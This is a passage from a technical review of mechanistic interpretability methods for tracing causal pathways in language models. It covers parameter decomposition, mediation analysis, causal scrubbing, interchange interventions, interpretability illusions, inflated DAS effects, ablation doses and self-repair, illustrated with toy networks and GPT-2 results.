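When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, moving forward two days means turning through two sevenths of the circle, and the step from Sunday to Monday is the same as any other. Neither coordinate has a meaning alone, because several days can have similar values on it, so the natural node is the whole circle. When the researchers changed a model's position on the circle, its answers to questions about dates changed accordingly, so the model was using the circular arrangement.

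A dictionary can still describe such a shape by cutting it into pieces. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model tracks how many characters it has written since the last break and represents the count as a position along a curved line in a space of a few dimensions. Each learned feature covers one stretch of that line, and neighbouring stretches overlap. An attribution graph therefore shows one continuous quantity as several separate nodes. A larger dictionary could cut the line into smaller pieces, which would look like feature splitting even though no concept had split.

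Newer tools look for small subspaces instead of single directions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a method that represents a vision model's rabbit feature as a subspace of a few dimensions, with the ears and face at different positions. For a video of a walking wolf, the activations in the recovered subspace moved in step with the animal. Such a node is harder to label than a direction, because the researcher has to describe both the subspace and what each position in it means. An edge between two such nodes would also need more than one number, because the first node could rotate or bend the curve of activations in the second as well as strengthen it.

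### Decomposing the weights

The other alternative, parameter decomposition, starts with the weights, which are the same on every input. It splits them into components, each meant to implement one mechanism. The components have to add up to the original weights, so researchers don't need a substitute model that might compute the answer differently from the network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) set out a version of this in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

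$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each component reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. There are many ways to split a matrix like this, and most are meaningless. To find a useful one, the researchers train a small function that gives each component an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every input. They then run the network with altered weights,

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}$$

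where $m_c$ is a random number between $g_c$ and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays in full. One with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, down to nothing. Training keeps the network's output close to the original under these random changes, while a penalty pushes as many importances as possible towards 0.

This is a stricter standard than a single ablation. If the function rates a component as unimportant, the network has to tolerate its partial removal along with many random combinations of the others, so a wrong rating would show up as a change in the output. Components also needn't match individual neurons or heads, so a mechanism spread over several neurons can be one node once the researchers have grouped the components that belong together.

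Researchers tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms. It is much harder to check whether the method gives unique units in a large language model, because there is no known answer to compare with. The choice of penalty matters, as it does for autoencoders, because a stronger one favours fewer active components. Balsam expects researchers to end up using subspaces for the residual stream, neurons for the MLP layers, and parameter decomposition for attention. A pathway drawn that way would pass through three kinds of node, and researchers would need a common measure of influence before they could compare the edges between them.

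## What shows that the steps of a pathway are connected?

The evidence for the arrows in a circuit diagram varies widely in strength. Even good evidence for each arrow doesn't establish a whole pathway, because the signal on one arrow may be unrelated to the signal on the next.

### Ranking the evidence for one connection

The weakest evidence is that two nodes are often active together. A regular pattern rules out coincidence, but the nodes could share a cause without affecting each other. For instance, an earlier "Dallas" feature might activate both a "Texas" feature and a "cowboy" feature. Probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations, have the same weakness. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

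A large weight between two nodes is better evidence, because it shows that the network has a direct route from one to the other. But the first node may hardly vary on ordinary inputs, or the second may stay below its threshold whatever it receives. Weights are also hard to interpret in bulk. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) discusses a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. They write that its weights provide "no insight" into whether it compares the objects within each pair first and then compares the results.

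If changing the first node also changes the second, that is stronger evidence of a connection than finding both active together. A shared cause can't explain the second node's change, because the researcher changed the first node and left the input alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the first node affects the second directly or through other nodes, or whether the network's output depends on that effect.

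The strongest evidence comes from two experiments together. In the first, the researcher changes one node, A, and the output changes. In the second, the researcher makes the same change to A but holds the next node, B, at its original value, and the output no longer changes. Suppose changing A alone lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1. If the difference stays at 4 when B is held fixed, A's effect depends on B. If it falls to 2, most of the effect reaches the output by routes that avoid B.

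Inhibiting "Dallas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the answer, but some of that effect may have travelled along the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the Dallas graph. The second experiment would inhibit "Dallas" while holding the Texas features fixed, to measure how much of the effect depends on the Texas step.

### Arrows that don't form a path

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that, in neural networks, we usually can't assume that A influences C just because A influences B and B influences C.

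Suppose node B holds two numbers. Node A sets the first, $b_1 = 2A$, and node D sets the second, $b_2 = D$. Node C depends only on the second number, with $C = 3b_2$.

| Experiment | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, with A = 1 and D = 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Change A to 5 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Replace B with its value from an input where A = 5 and D = 6 | 10 | 6 | 18 |

In the diagram A → B → C, changing A changes B, and replacing B changes C, so both arrows pass their tests. But no value of A can affect C. The diagram joins two separate routes, one that ends at B and one that runs from D to C.

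Splitting B into $b_1$ and $b_2$ shows the mistake. Patching $b_1$ alone leaves C at 12, while patching $b_2$ alone raises it to 18. The corrected diagram has one arrow from A to $b_1$ and a separate path from D through $b_2$ to C.

Attention heads, whole layers and hand-made groups of features can all be coarse nodes of this kind. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call the operation that creates them a "variable merge", in which the new node takes over the arrows into and out of its parts. Each arrow in the merged diagram is still accurate, but the error comes from reading the arrows as a continuous path. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) criticises researchers for often leaving their causal units undefined, and this makes the error harder to spot.

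Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that influence carries from A to C. B must lie on every route from A to C, and A must be able to put B into every state that B can take. Mueller expects both to fail in most networks, because many neurons influence B at once and many routes avoid it. A path through the whole residual stream after a layer needs the same end-to-end check as any other path, although it has been suggested as an exception. Everything has to pass through the residual stream, which meets the first condition but doesn't guarantee the second. B in the table also meets the first condition, and the chain still fails because A can't change $b_2$.

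A circuit search that requires every node to affect the output may leave out the steps that build up an intermediate result. If the search only requires each node to affect the next one, the diagram may include many steps that make no difference to the answer.

Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Earlier researchers had traced how it continues a numbered list, judging nodes by their effect on the predicted number. Their circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with no incoming edges. Mueller instead traced what affected that feature, and found that features for particular numbers fed features for runs of numbers in any order, which in turn fed features for increasing sequences. The new graph also contained features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts used for the search more than the way the model counts.

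### Routes that cancel

A researcher who measures only the overall effect can also miss connections that exist. Suppose changing A raises the logit difference by 2 through node P and lowers it by 2 through node Q. If the logit difference starts at 3, it stays at 3, and A appears to do nothing. Changing A while holding Q fixed raises it to 5, and changing A while holding P fixed lowers it to 1.

Mueller retells a story with this structure from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say the boulder saved the hiker. The boulder both endangered the hiker and, by a separate route, prompted the escape. The hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

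Partial cancellation occurs in real circuits. In the indirect object identification circuit, a signal that reaches both the Name Movers and the opposing Negative Name Movers has a smaller overall effect than it has through the Name Movers alone.

Cancelling routes can also come from how a researcher divides a node. Suppose B in the earlier example is part of the residual stream, and the researcher measures it along the directions $n_1 = b_1 + b_2$ and $n_2 = b_1 - b_2$. Then C is $1.5(n_1 - n_2)$, which still equals $3b_2$. Changing A from 1 to 5 moves $n_1$ from 6 to 14 and $n_2$ from −2 to 6, but C stays at 12. Giving only $n_1$ its new value raises C to 24, and giving only $n_2$ its new value lowers C to 0.

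A diagram drawn with $n_1$ and $n_2$ shows two strong routes from A to C, worth +12 and −12, while one drawn with $b_1$ and $b_2$ shows none. Each diagram correctly predicts the effect of patching its own nodes, so patching alone isn't enough to choose between them. The second is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it, but the residual stream has no built-in axes that would determine which diagram is right.

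### Mediation and path-specific effects

Statisticians developed mediation analysis to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Interpretability researchers apply it to neural networks. For example, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) treats components of language models as mediators between an arithmetic question and its answer.

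Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output on prompt $a$ when the mediator $M$ takes the value it would have on prompt $a'$. If 1 stands for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, the effects are

$$\text{total} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In the example with P and Q, taking P as the mediator gives an indirect effect of +2, a direct effect of −2 and a total of 0.

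*Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) notes that the split between direct and indirect effects isn't unique. One could instead measure the indirect effect on the corrupted prompt and the direct effect with the mediator at its clean value. The two versions agree in a purely additive system, but they can disagree completely when signals multiply, as they do in attention and gated neurons.

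Suppose the output is $A \times M$, and $A$ and $M$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The total effect is 1. By the formulas above, the indirect effect is $1 - 0 = 1$ and the direct effect is 0, so the whole effect seems to pass through $M$. In the alternative version, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 1. Because the output needs both signals, no single number describes how much of the effect passes through $M$.

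The product also shows that even the strongest evidence for a connection can't establish that M is the only route to the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this evidence complete mediation, meaning that holding M at its corrupted value removes the whole effect. Complete mediation must occur if M is the only route, but it also occurs in the product, where the output also depends directly on A. Researchers can detect this direct dependence by copying the clean M into the corrupted run. That should restore the answer if M is the only route, but here the output stays at 0.

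Testing a longer pathway requires measuring its path-specific effect. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), a paper about bias in automated decisions, defines such an effect by treating the cause as having one value along the chosen paths and another value along all the others. Path patching does this in a neural network. It would measure the +2 through P and the −2 through Q separately, and would show no effect along the false path from A through B to C.

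A path-specific effect shows that a path can carry a change to the output, and how large the effect is for a given pair of prompts. When paths interact, that size also depends on which prompt supplies the values on the other paths. The effect doesn't show what information the path carries. For example, a path from a "Texas" feature might carry information about Texas or about American states in general.

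### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) tests a whole explanation at once, including what each node is supposed to represent. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. The method then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

Redwood Research describes a network that takes three numbers and checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation being tested, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D combines the results. The third number and node C are irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the method can give A the activation it had on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It can give C its activation on any input. Working backwards from the output, the method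 makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows in the same run. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

The method would reject the false path from A through B to C. If C depends only on A in an explanation, the method allows D to take random values, and C would then vary at random too.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. A score of 100% means the model's normal performance, and 0% means its performance against shuffled answers. The basic claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Adding an account of where two of those heads get their information gave 88%, and adding an account of the third head instead gave 84%. With both accounts, the score fell to 72%. The full explanation allowed many more swaps, with up to 51 inputs mixed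 in a single run, so small errors in several steps could add up.

A second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. A hypothesis based on the standard two-step account, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head, recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by expanding the hypothesis: letting the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, including more routes through the first layer, and treating separately three heads that attend to repeated tokens. The two-step path alone was therefore a poor summary of even this tiny model's behaviour.

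A high score shows that the model doesn't need the information the explanation leaves out, at least on the data tested, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. If every number above 3 in the data were also odd, the method couldn't distinguish a node that detects numbers above 3 from one that detects odd numbers.

An explanation can also score highly while leaving out some of the mechanisms involved. Suppose one mechanism adds 5 to the score of the right answer, a second adds 1, and an inhibiting one subtracts 1, for a total of 5. Testing an explanation that includes only the first mechanism means randomising the other two. If their contributions then average to zero, the total is still 5 and the explanation appears complete. Redwood Research names the Negative Name Movers as the kind of component that could be missed in this way.

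The method showed early promise, but Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, says the poor scores it gave helped convince the team to give up interpretability research. He still considers it the best available measure of how much an explanation accounts for, but doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. In a comment a few months after the research, the team also said it was confused about how to interpret the scores. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that explanations of tiny models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well. These results all come from small models and predate 2025.

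### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention makes a swap that should change the network's answer, whereas causal scrubbing makes swaps that shouldn't. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as the same operation on the network. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers also make the matching change in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's. If the two agree on every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means an accurate simplification of how it works.

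Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain the test with a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. The proposed algorithm first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. The hypothesis is that the network stores $S$ at a location, L.

The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activation at L, and then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activation copied into L. In the algorithm, the same swap replaces $S = 1 + 2 = 3$ with $S = 4 + 5 = 9$. The algorithm then adds the original $z = 3$ and gets 12, so the network should also answer 12, which is not the sum of either set of numbers.

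If the output were still 6, the network would not be using what the swap changed at L. An output of 15, the total for (4, 5, 6), would suggest that L holds the complete sum. An output of 9 could mean that L holds only $x$, giving $4 + 2 + 3$, or only $y$, giving $1 + 5 + 3$. With (4, 7, 6) as the second input, the output would be 9 if L held only $x$, 11 if it held only $y$ and 14 if it held their sum. Researchers test many pairs of inputs to separate such cases.

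The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Perfect accuracy on all pairs would show that L holds $x + y$ and that the network uses it as the algorithm does. This would be stronger evidence than a probe, which might find $x + y$ in a place the network doesn't use, or an ordinary patch, which tests whether the answer changes but usually not whether it changes to a predicted value.

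Passing the test doesn't reveal how the network computes $x + y$ before it reaches L, or whether several routes contribute to it. A different algorithm that makes the same predictions would also pass. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether their search would succeed in a network with random weights too. Stanford's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong locations may miss a structure that is present, so failure isn't conclusive either.

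In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition test on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. At each layer, they searched for a 256-dimensional part of the residual stream that behaved like a chosen quantity, such as $x$, $x + y$ or the full sum. The search learns a rotation of the activations, so the quantity doesn't have to line up with individual neurons.

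Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate. By layer 11, only the full sum passed the test. In between, the hypothesis that the model had already added $x$ and $y$ was only partly accurate, but it did better than the hypotheses for other pairs, probably because a transformer processes text from left to right and can't use $z$ when it processes $y$.

The full sum passed perfectly at every layer, including the early layers where the model hadn't yet added anything. This happened because copying across a part of the residual stream that carries everything the answer depends on will always produce the second input's answer, whether or not that part contains the sum. Pîslar and colleagues call the full sum the trivial hypothesis, since it is always accurate but gives no information about the steps in between.

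A hypothesis that passes on 70% of swaps may be mostly right, or it may be completely misleading and match the network for some other reason. To address this, the researchers apply different hypotheses to different inputs and use the trivial one for the rest. In one case on a second task, with true-or-false expressions, this combination explained 75% of inputs with perfect accuracy, while single hypotheses explained 50% or less. When the researchers required only 80% accuracy, every hypothesis they compared covered all the inputs, so a score at that level couldn't distinguish between them. The combined explanations also have a built-in advantage, because the researchers assigned inputs to hypotheses after measuring which ones worked.

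Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't move from one stage of the addition to the next in sharp steps, and that its middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. A diagram with a single node for $x + y$ in layer 7 would be correct for only some sums.

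## When does tracing show false connections or miss real ones?

Tracing can add a false edge to the diagram when an experiment changes the network's output through a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. It can miss a real edge when removing a route that the network does use hardly changes the output. Both errors can occur even when the software is correct and the researcher measures every effect accurately.

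### A route that only the patch opens

An attention head or layer may carry several signals at once, so researchers often patch only part of its activation, such as its value along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can open a route that the network never uses and still change the answer exactly as predicted.

Their example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden values and one output:

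$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the signal travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also copies the input but does not affect the output. The value $h_2$ feeds into the output with a weight of 2, but it is 0 for every input. This makes $h_2$ a dormant pathway, a route that could affect the output but does not vary on normal inputs.

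Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches it from a run on $x = 3$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The patch sets the sum $h_1 + h_2$ to 3, its value in the other run, and leaves the difference $h_1 - h_2$ at 1, so $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x = 3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $x = 1$, with $h_3$ from the other run | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
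| $x = 1$, with $h_1 + h_2$ from the other run | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both patches give an output of 3, so the outputs alone give a researcher equal reason to draw the path through $h_3$ or through $h_1$ and $h_2$. But the input can't change $h_2$, so no input could set it to 1. The patch to $h_1$ and $h_2$ does so by taking the difference in $h_1$ between the runs, which doesn't affect the output, and moving half of it into $h_2$.

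One could also describe this network as having two routes that cancel, since $2h_2 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2)$ and the patch changes only one of the terms in brackets. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in such a simple network. Rotating the three hidden axes turns the suspect direction into the one that carries the signal. In a transformer, a rotation like this would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

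### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. The S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 send the Name Movers a signal about the position of the repeated name. MLP layer 8 lies between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes very little to the task.

The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen change in the output. They trained one direction in MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, each meant to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. In the results below, a reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong one.

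| What the researchers copied | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the Name Movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

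Copying the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while copying one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on activity that cannot reach later parts of the model. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no influence on the output. These dimensions play the same role as $h_1$ in the toy network.

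The effect doesn't require anything the layer has learned. After replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, the researchers could still find a direction, and it had an even stronger effect. They expect to find such directions in most unused MLP layers between two communicating components. The neurons read the residual stream, so the signal appears in their activations, including the part of those activations that has no downstream effect. For almost any change to the stream, there is also a pattern of neuron activity that would produce it. A patch along the right mixture of that inactive part and such a pattern will look like a step in the pathway.

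The direction in the residual stream is more credible. Removing its unread part made little difference, and it closely matched the direction that most affects where the Name Movers attend (cosine similarity 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions). Everything written at the last position also has to pass through the residual stream, so the signal can't bypass the place where the researchers patched it.

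Research on how models store facts has the same problem. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found single directions in MLP layers that could change the model's answer to factual questions, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The effect vanished when they copied the whole layer or removed the unread part of the direction. They also examined ROME, which rewrites a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights. In layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction that relies on the unread part. This could explain an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer belongs to the pathway that recalls the fact.

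### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these directions interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations in real networks nearly always vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a correct direction will often also have a part that doesn't affect those layers.

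Their example is $h_3$, the value that carries the signal in the toy network. Lowering $h_2$ by 0.4 while raising $h_3$ by 0.8 leaves $2h_2 + h_3$ unchanged, so this combined change does not affect the output. The $h_3$ direction partly overlaps with the direction of this change, and removing the overlap leaves the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that patching along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so $y$ rises from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3. The test would then reject the only route that the network uses.

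This result depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching, and Wu and colleagues say this makes the failure worse. The arithmetic gives the opposite result, because the rescaled patch raises $y$ to 3. But the suspect direction also gives 3, since the output reads only one combination of hidden values and both directions leave the same remainder. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. GPT-2 provides better evidence. Removing the unread part there cut the effect of the MLP direction by about 70% and that of the residual-stream direction by less than 10%.

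Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. The comparable figure in one of their own studies was about 85%. Makelov and colleagues used the logit difference because several components usually share a signal like this one. Patching one component may halve the model's preference without changing its answer, but patching three such components together would change it.

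Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the final version of the original paper, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence about structure hidden in the network. Even so, an edge through MLP layer 8 can be false, because an edge in a traced pathway is a claim about ordinary inputs, while the learned direction shows what GPT-2 does when someone alters its activations in a particular way. Copying the layer's real activations from one ordinary input to another moved the answer slightly in the wrong direction, which is strong evidence against that edge.

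### Why a learned part can exceed the whole

In the GPT-2 results, the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it. Researchers have often taken a larger effect as stronger evidence that they have found the right part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that most of the extra effect comes from how researchers train the direction.

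Let $\Delta$ be the change in a state between two runs and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to that state. For small changes, copying the whole state changes the output by $w^{\top}\Delta$, and patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

$$(w^{\top} d)(d^{\top} \Delta)$$

If researchers divide the state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

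In the toy network, going from $x = 1$ to $x = 3$ changes the state by $\Delta = (2, 0, 2)$, and the output reads $w = (0, 2, 1)$. Copying the whole state raises $y$ by 2. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, and it raises $y$ by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^{\top}\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(2 + \sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{8}\big) \approx 4.16$$

The output would then be 5.16, although the run that supplied the values gives only 3. The rest of the state would lower $y$ by 2.16. A method that searches for the largest effect would choose this direction over $h_3$.

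Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the intended answer. This training therefore tends to favour directions with inflated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last state before the output in 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. Copying that whole state from one run into another reproduces the first run's answer exactly, which gives a reliable reference. DAS produced a larger effect than the reference in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the reference, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that training aimed at the reference value, the median result was 3.0% away from it.

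They also tested 18,221 locations (each one part of the sentence at one layer) inside six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the answer even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. A map based on DAS would include these locations in the pathway. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input, but about one in ten was larger than 43%.

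Much of the DAS patch's extra effect passes through attention. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, processed a movie review containing the word "cherished". Copying the whole state at that word in layer 10 moved the answer about 10% as far as replacing the whole review did, while patching the DAS direction moved it 86% as far. With attention patterns held at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 9%. The learned direction had changed how much later positions attended to the word, rather than passing on the information already there.

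These results affect published comparisons of methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, the median DAS score is two to three times that of copying the whole state. A higher score doesn't show that DAS has located a concept more precisely, or that its direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues, for example, had separate evidence for their residual-stream direction. The tests inside the models covered only single directions. The calculation for small changes is less accurate inside a network than at its output, but the main comparison doesn't rely on that calculation because the researchers measured both effects by running the models.

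### Activations outside the normal range

The patch in the toy network created the state $(2, 1, 1)$, which no input can produce. Ablation can also create states like this, and the resulting damage may look like the loss of a connection.

Suppose a head has an activation $a$ that varies between 9 and 11 on ordinary inputs. A later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(8 - a)$, and the model subtracts this output from the logit difference. On ordinary inputs the neuron's output is always 0, so the head has no influence on the answer through it. Zero ablation sets $a$ to 0, which raises the neuron's output to 8 and lowers a logit difference of 4 to −4. The head then appears to supply something the model needs to answer correctly, but setting $a$ to its average of 10 instead leaves the logit difference at 4.

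Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such replacements on one scale. They take two prompts with opposite answers and find the midpoint $m$ and the difference $\Delta$ between a component's activations on them. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the component its activation from the other prompt. If a head's activation is 9 on the original prompt and 11 on the other, the midpoint is $m = 10$ and the difference is $\Delta = 2$. Zero ablation is then a dose of 10, which puts the activation ten times as far from the midpoint as either real value. If a component's activations on the two prompts are −1 and 1, zero ablation is a dose of 0 and removes only the difference between the prompts.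 Zero ablation can therefore be a mild intervention on one component and an extreme one on another, and the choice between it and resampling can affect whether a group of neurons seems to matter.

Mean ablation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an average over a whole dataset may be far from the midpoint for a particular pair of prompts. Checking each value separately isn't enough either, because the combination may still be abnormal. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the problem can't be detected from the size of the change. Patching along one direction never moves the state further than the full difference between the two runs, but it can still activate a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. They cite Grant and colleagues (2026), who distinguish such cases from harmless departures from normal states, which don't affect the model's behaviour.

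### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation can also make a connection look weaker than it is. When researchers ablate the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, the backup heads partly replace them, so a single ablation underestimates how much the model normally relies on the Name Movers.

McGrath and colleagues described a similar effect between whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They measured this using each layer's direct effect on the score of the most likely next word in prompts that test factual recall. Most ablations affected only a few later layers. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the word that the model currently favours.

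*The Hydra Effect* reports compensation even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages spare routes by switching off random parts of the network during training. Dropout therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the compensation.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. A simple fixed rule can produce the same measurements, although the term suggests that a later component responds to damage. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, head C subtracts half of whatever A adds, and everything else contributes 1.

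| | A | C | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 3 | −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A ablated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating A lowers the logit difference by only 1.5, although A directly contributed 3. C counteracts A's contribution by the same rule in both runs, so C's own contribution rises from −1.5 to 0 when A is removed. This rise makes C appear to compensate for half of the loss.

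According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda (2024) carried out the most systematic study of self-repair. They found neurons in late MLP layers that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. They attributed another part of the effect to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream, and concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

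Ahmad and colleagues argue that components like C do explain it. They had four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these core neurons step by step and measured how much later components contributed to the right answer. If a component were a spare that switches on in an emergency, its contribution would stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough and then rise. If it always opposes the core neurons, its contribution should follow a straight line,

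$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the component's baseline and $\gamma$ is negative. In the example, C's contribution is −1.5 when A is intact and 0 when A's signal is gone, so its baseline is 0 and $\gamma = -1.5$.

Of the 81 later neurons and directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which the researchers call counterweights. The other 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Components whose weights read the core neurons' output more strongly tended to have steeper slopes. In one neuron of Qwen2.5-7B, the contribution went from −5.7 to 8.7 as the researchers removed and then reversed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers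 checked.

This is good evidence that much self-repair is ordinary opposition that ablation uncovers. The 52 to 16 split shouldn't be generalised, though, because the researchers tested only one task in these models and had selected components that write words related to truth and falsehood. They also applied the method to the indirect object identification circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could affect followed the line, all as counterweights. The other three may involve other mechanisms.

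The edge from A to C therefore belongs in the pathway diagram, even though C works against the right answer. Researchers also need to state whether they are reporting A's direct contribution of 3 or its total effect of 1.5.

### AND and OR gates

Changing one component at a time can miss connections even when no other component compensates for the change. Which ones it misses depends on whether researchers corrupt an activation in a clean run or restore one in a corrupted run.

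Suppose a component receives two inputs, each equal to 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) distinguishes three ways the component can combine them. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and an ADDER gate outputs their sum.

| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, one input corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, one input restored |
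|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

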